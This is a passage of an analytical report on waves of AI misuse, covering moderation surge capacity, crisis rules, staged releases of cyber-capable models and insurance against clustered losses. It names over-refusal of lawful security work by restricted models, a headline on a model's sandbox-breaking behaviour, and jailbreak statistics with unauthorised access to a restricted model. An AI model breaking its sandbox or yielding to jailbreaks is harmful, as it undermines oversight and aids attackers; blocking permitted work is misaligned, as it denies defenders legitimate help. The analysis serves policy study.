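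Defenders can't book staff for the date of an unscheduled trigger, but they may know roughly how often such events happen. GIFCT's 28 activations in 2026 average one every 11 days. Attacks at that rate could easily justify the cost of a permanent duty team. Wars that affect a platform's whole workload are much rarer, so it is better to cover them with trained staff who normally do other work.

### Crisis plans and emergency powers

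Britain's rules rely on moving staff. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) recommends that social media companies and similar services write a plan for any serious threat to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal content or content harmful to children. The recommendation covers large services with at least a medium risk of certain harms, and smaller ones if the risk is high. The plan should list the warning signs the company will monitor and name a crisis team with enough senior people to make quick decisions. During a crisis, large services should also give the police a direct line. The company should review how the plan worked when the crisis ends, or after 90 days if it continues.

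Ofcom estimates that a large service would spend £4,600 to £10,900 on writing the plan and £2,600 to £10,100 on training the team. The total would be at most £21,000, which is too little to hire many moderators. Ofcom expects services to redeploy the moderators they already have, and it assumes they employ enough to meet their existing legal duties. A company that has cut its moderation staff to the minimum can't redeploy anyone without neglecting other work.

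The plans cover terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, foreign interference and some violent content. Several groups asked Ofcom to add other harms, but it declined to add fraud or child sexual abuse, which it said need routine, long-term action. It also said misinformation is outside its powers unless the content is illegal or harmful to children. A wave of bank scams would fall outside the rules, and a repeat of the Grok wave probably would too, because intimate-image abuse isn't on the list.

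The rules came into force on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a list of developments by the law firm Reed Smith. It's too early to judge their results. They respond to the riots that followed a fatal attack in Southport in July 2024, when false and hateful posts helped to spread the violence. Work on the measure began that October, according to Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*, so it took two years to put in place.

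As written, the EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Under Article 36, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, the European Commission can order very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to a serious threat, and to take measures against it. The Commission can do this only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The law's definition of a crisis is broader than Ofcom's and includes wars, natural disasters and pandemics.

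Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which companies help to draw up and test in advance. These can include a commitment to adapt the resources a company devotes to reports, complaints and risk reduction. This is the closest the Act comes to surge staffing, but such a commitment could mean ten extra reviewers or a thousand. There seems to be no published Commission decision under Article 36 or evidence of what an Article 48 protocol has achieved in a crisis.

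### AI moderators and the staff behind them

AI moderation can add capacity within minutes and doesn't get tired, but accuracy is a difficulty. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation, but a figure covering several months would hide a fortnight when errors rose. No platform seems to have published an error rate for a wave in 2025 or 2026.

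When most posts are lawful, a small rise in a tool's error rate can remove many more of them. Suppose there are 100,000 posts a day about a war, 2,000 of which are fakes that break the rules. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the other posts takes down 1,800 fakes and 980 lawful posts. If the company loosens the threshold so that the tool catches 95 per cent of the fakes but wrongly removes 5 per cent of the other posts, it takes down 1,900 fakes and 4,900 lawful posts, which is 100 more fakes and 3,920 more lawful posts. If a quarter of the people affected by the wrongful removals complain, the company gets 1,225 complaints a day, enough to occupy the whole 1,200-case team from the earlier example.

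Waves also bring the material that these tools handle worst, such as output from a new image generator or footage of an event that began yesterday. During the Iran war, EDMO found that Grok had mistaken images of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a traditional festival in Spain, though this doesn't indicate the error rate of a specialised moderation system. People also claimed that genuine videos of Israel's prime minister were AI-made, so a tool that learned from users' reports could have removed real evidence that he was alive.

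It is safer to use AI to group duplicates and put urgent cases first, and to leave doubtful removals to people. Even this works only if companies run the tools, and O'Brien and Culloty found no evidence that platforms in Ireland scanned for AI-generated election content and labelled it before anyone complained. Their own team used AI detectors as an extra check, but an analyst trained in digital forensics assessed each item before the team flagged it.

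A company that cuts trust and safety staff therefore loses reviewing time as well as people who know a country's politics, can spot a new kind of fake and can correct the AI when it goes wrong. It may not notice the loss on an ordinary day, when the tools handle familiar cases well. Companies rarely publish how many trained people they could move to a crisis within a day, which would be a more useful figure than total staff.

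### The risk to lawful speech

The main objection to emergency measures is that companies under pressure will remove too much. When negotiators added the crisis mechanism to the Digital Services Act in 2022, ARTICLE 19's *EU*, a joint statement with other civil society groups, expressed serious concerns. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that the mechanism would allow far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression. The posts at risk include eyewitness footage, political argument and journalism, which people need most during a war or a riot.

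Ofcom accepts that a company might put speed before accuracy and remove more posts that are lawful, but says its rules don't specify what companies must remove and each company decides whether there is a crisis. It also argues that the danger to the public can justify more mistakes, because crises are rare.

That last argument depends on a good definition of a crisis. Companies could start to treat every tense week as one. GIFCT's growing number of activations shows that organisations can come to use an emergency system often, though an activation there doesn't oblige anyone to remove anything. The 90-day limit helps, but a company could declare a new crisis as soon as it expires.

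The Irish results suggest that platforms may also do too little when action is voluntary. They can't show whether platforms removed too much, because the researchers flagged only posts they thought broke the rules. Someone would have to check a random sample of the posts a platform removed during a wave and count the lawful ones. Ofcom's rules make this harder than necessary, because companies must keep a record of their review after a crisis but don't have to publish it.

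## Can a wave be made smaller before it starts?

Companies can probably make some waves smaller by withholding a new model's most dangerous functions from most users, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with hacking abilities in 2026. Nobody can say how much misuse this prevented, because neither company seems to have published daily counts of abuse before and after a release. Fees, identity checks and limits on each account should deter casual abusers, but people who misuse AI for a living can pay, lie or open more accounts.

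### Spreading a release over weeks

In a staged release, a company admits users in groups, so that people don't all start experimenting on the same day. Spreading the misuse over a few weeks helps only modestly. In the backlog example, the ten-day wave added about 36,000 cases and left a backlog of 33,000. If the same cases arrived evenly over 30 days, the backlog would still reach 27,000, and the team would clear it no sooner, on about the 121st day after the wave began. To avoid a backlog altogether, the company would have to spread the cases over about 17 weeks.

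Staging helps more if the company fixes weaknesses along the way. If it learns enough in the first 10 of the 30 days to halve the misuse in the remaining 20, the backlog peaks at about 15,000 and is gone by about day 80.

Staged release makes lawful users wait. It fails if the early users are unlike the later ones, since security professionals testing a model won't reveal what bored teenagers will ask it for. It also fails if the stages are too short. Sora 2 required an invitation, but people still downloaded it a million times in five days.

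### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems first.

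| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with safeguards: general release. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards: vetted organisations |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: nobody, after a US government order |
| By 1 July | Fable 5: general access restored |
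| 6 October | Mythos 5.1: security professionals can apply through an expanded programme |
| November | Mythos 5.2: vetted organisations only |

The public therefore got a model of this class after nine weeks. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the version with fewer safeguards was still open only to vetted organisations seven months after the first announcement.

Anthropic reported in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

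Repairs went more slowly. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan free software and reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By convention, the finder of a flaw gives developers 90 days before publishing it. Fable 5 came out only 63 days after the project began, so even a flaw reported on the first day could still have been unpatched.

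Anthropic was relying on Fable 5's safeguards to cover that gap, and outsiders had little evidence by which to judge them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, the company wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards. A week later it judged its safeguards ready for general release. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request.

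A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for a contractor (Fortune, 2026). A few curious intruders are not a wave, but the episode shows that restricting access can fail on the first day.

There seems to be no independent evidence that the restriction reduced attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's capabilities, and the partners' results show that defenders used the model. A better test would compare attacks on the partners' software with attacks on similar software outside the project, before and after April.

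Firefox's experience also suggests that one head start may not last, and that defenders may need a new one for each stronger model. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. That same month, OpenAI said that its new model had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

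### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave different users access to different functions of the same model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give the model's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first, then extend access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, but gave no date for the extension. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name.

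Everyone else got a limited version, which can review and patch code but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Selected organisations got this version first, on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A gap of days is too short to spread out adoption much, so any reduction in misuse would have to come mainly from the refusals.

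In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI tries to prevent this by refusing more requests from accounts it considers risky and by monitoring those accounts across conversations.

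OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted. They might interrupt lawful security work and even long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### Who gets through the checks

Daybreak shows how verified access works. Applicants prove their identity, sign legal statements about how they will use the model and accept monitoring, according to Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (2026). From 1 September, individuals also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026).

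Defenders who pass the checks may still get almost no help with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary users and 2 per cent for users in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the upper tier, completed 95 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

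Letting in more defenders also makes it more likely that access will leak. Suppose each vetted user has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent with 50 users, 18 per cent with 200, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Monitoring may catch a leak before it does much damage, but some leaks are likely in a programme with thousands of members.

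A company can avoid part of this problem by giving users results instead of access to the model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes tools in which Mythos 5 gives users only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. A hospital can then repair its software without having a general hacking assistant, although someone who develops security tools may need more than these outputs.

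### Limits and fees

A daily limit on requests per account works best when a few people cause most of the misuse. If 990 people each make five abusive requests a day and ten people each make 1,000, the total is 14,950, and a limit of 20 per account cuts it to 5,150. If the same total came from 2,990 people making five requests each, the limit would change nothing. The ten heavy users could also return to 1,000 requests a day by using 50 accounts each, so the limit needs to be combined with something that makes new accounts harder to open, such as a fee or an identity check.

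Fees deter people looking for amusement, but do much less to stop those who expect to make money. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, or about $1,270 each. A criminal gang could easily afford a few at that price. Fees are harder on students and volunteers, and identity checks can shut out people who lack accepted documents or fear their own government.

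There seems to be no good measurement of any of these barriers alone, since even Grok's paywall may have coincided with tighter filters.

### Turning a function off

The clearest recent shutdown followed a US government order on 12 June that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was unrelated to any measured wave of misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reports that general access to Fable 5 returned about two and a half weeks later.

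A company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. But the shutdown also cut off defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so anyone whose misuse didn't need the strongest model could carry on. Nobody has published misuse counts from before, during and after the shutdown.

A narrower restriction blocks fewer legitimate uses. An image service could stop editing photographs of real people for the week of an election but continue to edit landscapes and cartoons. Fable 5 does something similar all year by passing risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said in June that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Even at that rate, most of the people affected can be innocent. If 4 per cent of a million sessions were affected, including all 1,000 malicious ones, 39,000 of the 40,000 affected sessions would still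 be lawful.

Taking away advertising income is narrower still, because people can keep posting. It deters only those who want the money, as does X's penalty for undisclosed AI war videos, whose effect is unknown. A platform could act earlier than X did by holding all earnings from posts about a war for a month, which would give fact-checkers time to review the posts before anyone was paid. Journalists who film real events would also have to wait for their money.

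### Elections and wars as release dates

It is hard to find a developer that has publicly postponed, or publicly refused to postpone, an image or video model because of a particular election or war. Companies rarely explain their release dates, so a delay of this kind could go unnoticed. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 eight weeks before the US midterms. It did delay parts of Astra's development and release, but because of the model's abilities rather than the timing of any outside event.

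Postponing one model would probably have done little to protect the midterms, since the Brennan Center's tests showed that forgers already had others. A delay makes more sense when a model can do something that no other can, and when people would have no time before the vote to learn what its fakes look like. In that case, waiting a few weeks does lawful users little harm. But a company that serves the whole world can't time its releases around every election, since four European countries voted within about a month in the spring of 2026. It could instead release the model everywhere and block realistic pictures of candidates in the countries about to vote.

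Wars are harder because nobody knows when they will end. A company that waited for peace might wait for years while its rivals released similar tools.

Delay also keeps tools from defenders. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have an ability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". His company sells security products, but Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. But the 200 were unusually important. Anthropic estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

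The argument is much weaker for image and video models, because a fact-checker doesn't need to make fakes to expose them. But companies that build detectors do need examples, and a developer could send them a large sample of pictures from a new model a month before releasing the model to the public.

### Rivals and models that anyone can copy

One company's restraint limits misuse only while the other available models are less capable. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Less than five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. OpenAI also restricted the most dangerous functions, so the two companies' precautions have reinforced each other so far.

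Open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers can't recall the copies. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The best closed models still seem to have an advantage in the hardest work, since the open models Hacktron tried could not adapt the PHP2Shell attack. If an open-weight model catches up, everyone will get the dangerous capabilities on the day it is released, and the restrictions on Mythos and Astra will have postponed that wave of misuse.

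Delaying general access can still help if maintainers use the time to patch flaws that newcomers could otherwise exploit. Less can be fixed in advance with an image tool, so a company that only delays access may see much the same rush of fakes a month later.

### Counting abuse around a launch

A company could show whether its measures work by publishing the daily number of abusive requests per thousand, from a few weeks before a release until a couple of months after it. It could wait to publish until the period is over, to avoid advertising a trick that still works. The count should include requests the model refused, with a separate figure for those it answered.

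The company should also publish the daily total, because a launch that brings in more users can increase abuse without changing the rate. It should judge requests from before and after the launch by the same standard, because a more sensitive filter would raise the count by itself. Human reviewers could check a random sample of 10,000 requests a day. If the abusive share rose from two in every thousand to three, they would find about 20 abusive requests a day before the launch and 30 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. They would find about 140 in the week before the launch and 210 in the week after it, a difference that would very rarely be due to chance.

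Blocked requests need checking as well. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says that the safeguards are just as robust. If so, lawful users have gained a great deal. But fewer blocks could also mean that more abuse gets through. The only way to tell is to count both the lawful requests that were blocked and the abusive ones that were allowed.

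A staged release allows a stronger test. If a company chose at random which accounts got a new function first, it could compare misuse by those accounts with misuse over the same days by accounts still waiting. A war or an election would affect both groups, so any lasting difference would come from the function itself. The company could test a daily limit or a fee in the same way. It would still miss abusers who moved to a rival's service unless rivals provided similar figures.

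## Could a synchronised wave turn many small harms into a catastrophe?

A wave could turn attacks that defenders normally contain into a catastrophe, but only if serious attackers act at the same time and overload those defenders. The best-documented waves of 2025 and 2026 were mostly low-skill abuse, and none ended in catastrophe. The case for concern therefore rests more on arithmetic and on how other disasters have spread than on examples of AI misuse.

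### Five attacks a year, spread out or bunched

If attackers act independently, the number of attacks in a year is fairly predictable, so defenders can staff for it. But the same number of attacks bunched together can overwhelm them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 actors are capable of a serious attack, each has a 10 per cent chance of attempting one in a given year, and responders can handle two attempts a week. On average, there would be five attempts a year. If they fell at random through the year, the chance of at least one week with three or more attempts would be about 0.7 per cent.

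Now suppose that the expected total is still five attempts a year, but half of them fall in one week after a trigger. Each actor then has a 5 per cent chance of acting that week. The chance that none of the 50 actors does so is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The chance of exactly one attempt is 20 per cent and of exactly two 26 per cent, which leaves about 46 per cent for three or more.

| Share of expected attempts in the trigger week | Chance of overload if responders can handle two a week | The same, if they can handle four in the trigger week |
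|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.7% | – |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 13% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |

The risk of overload depends heavily on what share of the year's attempts the trigger attracts. A tenth adds little risk, while half makes overload almost as likely as not. The yearly total varies by the same amount in every row, so we couldn't tell from annual counts which row matches reality.

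Bunching raises the expected harm only if attacks do more damage when responders are overloaded. Say an attempt costs £1 million if responders can handle it and £10 million if they can't. The expected cost is then about £5.1 million a year with no trigger and £12.7 million if a trigger pushes half the attempts into one week. If every attempt cost £1 million regardless, the expected cost would be £5 million in both cases.

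Bunching also matters less when one successful attack would be a catastrophe by itself. In the example, the chance that at least one actor tries something during the year is 99.5 per cent, whatever the timing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that the damage from cyberattacks probably has a "fat tail", meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the expected total. In that case yearly harm is hard to predict even if the attacks are not bunched.

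### Do capable attackers respond to events?

Some groups clearly act on an event when it gives them a means of attack. Chinese espionage groups, for example, were trying to exploit the React flaw within hours of its announcement, while many servers were still unpatched.

Attackers show less sign of such haste when an event gives them only a motive. Iran's state hackers seemed mostly quiet at the start of the 2026 war, though some of their work may have gone unnoticed. Skilled attackers also have reasons to avoid acting during a crisis, because their work depends on secrecy and a crisis makes their targets more watchful.

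But an attacker can prepare in advance and wait for a public event before striking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* cites a 2024 US government advisory about Chinese state hackers who had broken into American critical infrastructure and kept their access. Hackers in that position have already done the slow work and could wait for a war before doing any damage. Several teams might then strike in the same week, but they would be coordinating on one government's orders, and the threat of retaliation might deter them in a way that it couldn't deter 50 unconnected strangers.

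Researchers could investigate this by comparing the dates of serious attacks with the dates of wars, elections and other public events. They would need to know both when each attacker first got in and when the damage was done, because an attacker may have got in before the event and done the damage after it.

AI may also increase the number of capable actors. In a statement issued in London in April, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology (cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives the opposing view of some experts, who argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

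Those obstacles would also make it harder for novices to act at the same time. A person with an image generator can respond to a war the evening it breaks out, but a project with many difficult steps takes some people much longer than others. If 25 people started on the day a war broke out and needed anywhere from one to 50 weeks, an average of one would finish every two weeks. A trigger can therefore lead many people to decide to attack at the same time, but their attacks would be spread out unless they had finished preparing before the trigger came.

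### Can abuse that takes little skill add up?

Most known waves involved fake images, false claims or floods of web traffic, and the largest modelled increases in cyberattacks came from fairly unskilled attackers. The Grok images harmed a great many people, which is reason enough to prevent a repeat. But the harm grew roughly in line with the number of images, and ten times as many would not have shut down a hospital or a power station.

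Some small acts have a combined effect that none has alone. One withdrawal does a bank no damage, but a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank can destroy it. A denial-of-service attack works similarly. AI-made rumours could in principle start a bank run, though there is no documented case.

Minor abuse could also hide a serious attack. Suppose a security team can examine 100 alerts a day, and one of that day's alerts is serious. If there are 100 alerts, the team will examine the serious one. If a wave raises the number to 1,000 and the team can't tell them apart, it has a 10 per cent chance of examining the serious one that day. Good sorting removes much of this danger, unless the serious attack looks like the minor abuse.

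### When one harm makes another worse

Harms can compound when one of them disables the services that deal with the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

A cyberattack on an emergency service could have a similar effect. An ambulance service might normally get 50 calls in six hours, so an attack that disabled its dispatch system for that long would delay 50 calls. If an explosion in the city tripled the number of calls during those six hours, the attack would delay 150. If the explosion had happened a month later, with the system working, the service might have coped with all the extra calls, leaving only the 50 delays from the attack.

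Cyberattacks can cause physical damage. A German government report from 2014 describes attackers who got into a steel mill's network through deceptive emails. They caused an uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace, which did massive damage.

Compounding also makes it less safe to rely on several layers of defence, which is the usual advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends independent layers, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. If a model's filters, a platform's moderators and the police each independently miss one case in ten, one case in 1,000 gets past all three. But a wave can strain all three in the same week. If each then misses half the cases, still independently, one in eight gets through.

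This is the most plausible way for a wave to become a catastrophe, because the attackers don't all need to be highly capable. But it requires a particular combination of failures. Emergency services keep manual procedures and can call on neighbouring areas, so losing a computer system doesn't always stop the service.

### A trigger warns defenders too

Defenders hear about a war or an election when attackers do, and sometimes earlier, so they could add capacity for the trigger week. If responders can handle four attempts that week instead of two, the chance of overload falls from 46 to 10 per cent (last column of the table). They don't need the extra capacity for the other 51 weeks.

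*Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper by staff at the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, describes a rapid regulatory response to Claude Mythos Preview. Financial authorities around the world raised urgent concerns about the model while access to it was still restricted. The paper leaves open whether such models will help attackers or defenders more, but warns that an attacker with one could exploit unpatched flaws in widely used software and cause losses at thousands of organisations at once.

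Being on alert also has drawbacks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American laboratories received large numbers of harmless powder samples because the public was vigilant. A warning helps most when it gives responders more capacity, and it may hinder them if it mainly produces more reports. Extra staff also can't do much about an attack that is over within minutes.

### Overlapping triggers in 2026

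Triggers can multiply one another's effects. If a new model doubles the number of people able to make a convincing fake, and a war triples the share of them who want to, the number of fakes rises sixfold. Something like this may have happened in June 2025, when war broke out weeks after the release of Veo 3.

Waves of misuse should often overlap even if their triggers are unrelated. Suppose six triggers fall on random dates in a year, and each raises misuse for two weeks. There is about a 72 per cent chance that at least two overlap, but only about a 7 per cent chance that three are active at once.

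A war, an election and a model release nearly coincided in April 2026. European fact-checkers were still dealing with false claims about the war on Iran, Hungary held its election, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. Yet AI-made content made up a smaller share of fact-checks than in March. This is only weak evidence against a large combined effect, because the model came out late in the month.

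Events overlapped again in October. The PHP flaws became public 13 days before the US midterms, soon after a series of violent attacks had kept the technology industry's counter-terrorism forum busy. The flaws led to few confirmed break-ins, and foreign influence campaigns did not surge around election day.

One reason may be that different people had to respond to each event. Engineers who patch web servers don't usually check claims about ballots. An overlap is more dangerous when both events need the same staff, or when the second event comes before staff have recovered from the first. A moderation team that needs 111 days to clear one backlog will still be behind if another wave arrives two months later. Two overlaps without a disaster are too few to show that the next one will be harmless.

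### What risk assessments leave out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers malicious use by type, with separate sections on criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. In discussing resilience, it notes that weakness in one area can worsen problems in another, and that there is little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks.

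*Toward Quantitative Modeling* makes it easier to see where clustering would have to enter. For each type of attack, it calculates:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

In the fifty-actor example, the first two terms are 50 and 0.1 whether the attempts are spread out or bunched together. The formula therefore gives the same answer unless the chance of success or the damage depends on how many other attacks are under way, and the model has no term for that. Each simulation takes all its estimates from a single expert, who may be pessimistic about several factors at once, so the model does include correlation between an expert's estimates, but not between attackers.

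The study acknowledges that it doesn't model in detail how defenders would react, and that it doesn't model extreme losses separately. It suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount, the figure that clustering would change most. Its list of possible targets includes emergency services, but none of its nine scenarios involves an attack on them.

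Despite these omissions, yearly expected harm is a reasonable measure for phishing or ordinary ransomware, where one victim's loss has little effect on the next victim's. It is a poor guide to whether responders could cope with many incidents in the same week.

### How insurers handle losses that arrive together

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether harms happen together. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in any year, expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If instead one event hits every client once a century, the average is still ten a year, but the insurer gets no claims in 99 of those years and 1,000 in the other. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion article, argues that some cyber risks may become difficult to insure for this reason.

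Currat and colleagues call this accumulation risk and consider it a major concern in cyber insurance. They warn that the classic pricing method, which multiplies the frequency of losses by their size, probably underestimates the links between risks. Insurers therefore also simulate extreme events. In 2022, for example, British regulators tested how insurers would fare after a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a widespread ransomware attack. Many insurers rely on models from three main suppliers, and these models can give different results for the same set of policies.

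Most of this work concerns a shared weakness. Artemis, a news service on reinsurance, quotes an analyst at the modelling company CyberCube who warns that dependence on a few AI suppliers could make losses more correlated. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports a similar warning about flaws in widely used models. In these cases a single failure harms many victims, unlike the fifty-actor example, where many attackers act at once. An insurer can reduce the risk from a shared failure by choosing clients that use different cloud companies, but this does little if a war prompts separate attacks on all those clients.

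Some specialists doubt that AI will be the deciding factor. Two of them told Insurance Business, for its article *How AI-fuelled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering*, that AI could accelerate an event with correlated losses but was unlikely to be its sole trigger. They thought the variety and resilience of digital systems mattered more. This is a reasonable objection to blaming AI for every correlated loss, but AI can still make an otherwise manageable event unmanageable by speeding it up.

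Insurers limit their losses by capping payouts, excluding some events and passing part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Currat and colleagues report that reinsurers received between half and three-quarters of cyber premiums from 2022 to 2024. Five companies dominate that market, so a large joint loss would fall heavily on a few firms. Policies commonly exclude attacks by states, and the law firm Fenwick describes new exclusions for AI risks ahead of the 2026 renewals. Caps and exclusions help insurers survive a joint loss by leaving more of it with the victims.

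Cyber insurance covers only about 1 per cent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Currat and colleagues suggest partly government-backed pools for losses too large or uncertain for private insurers. Such a pool could keep a hospital or a supplier from going bankrupt after an attack, but it would not provide more responders during the week of the attack unless its members also paid for them in advance.
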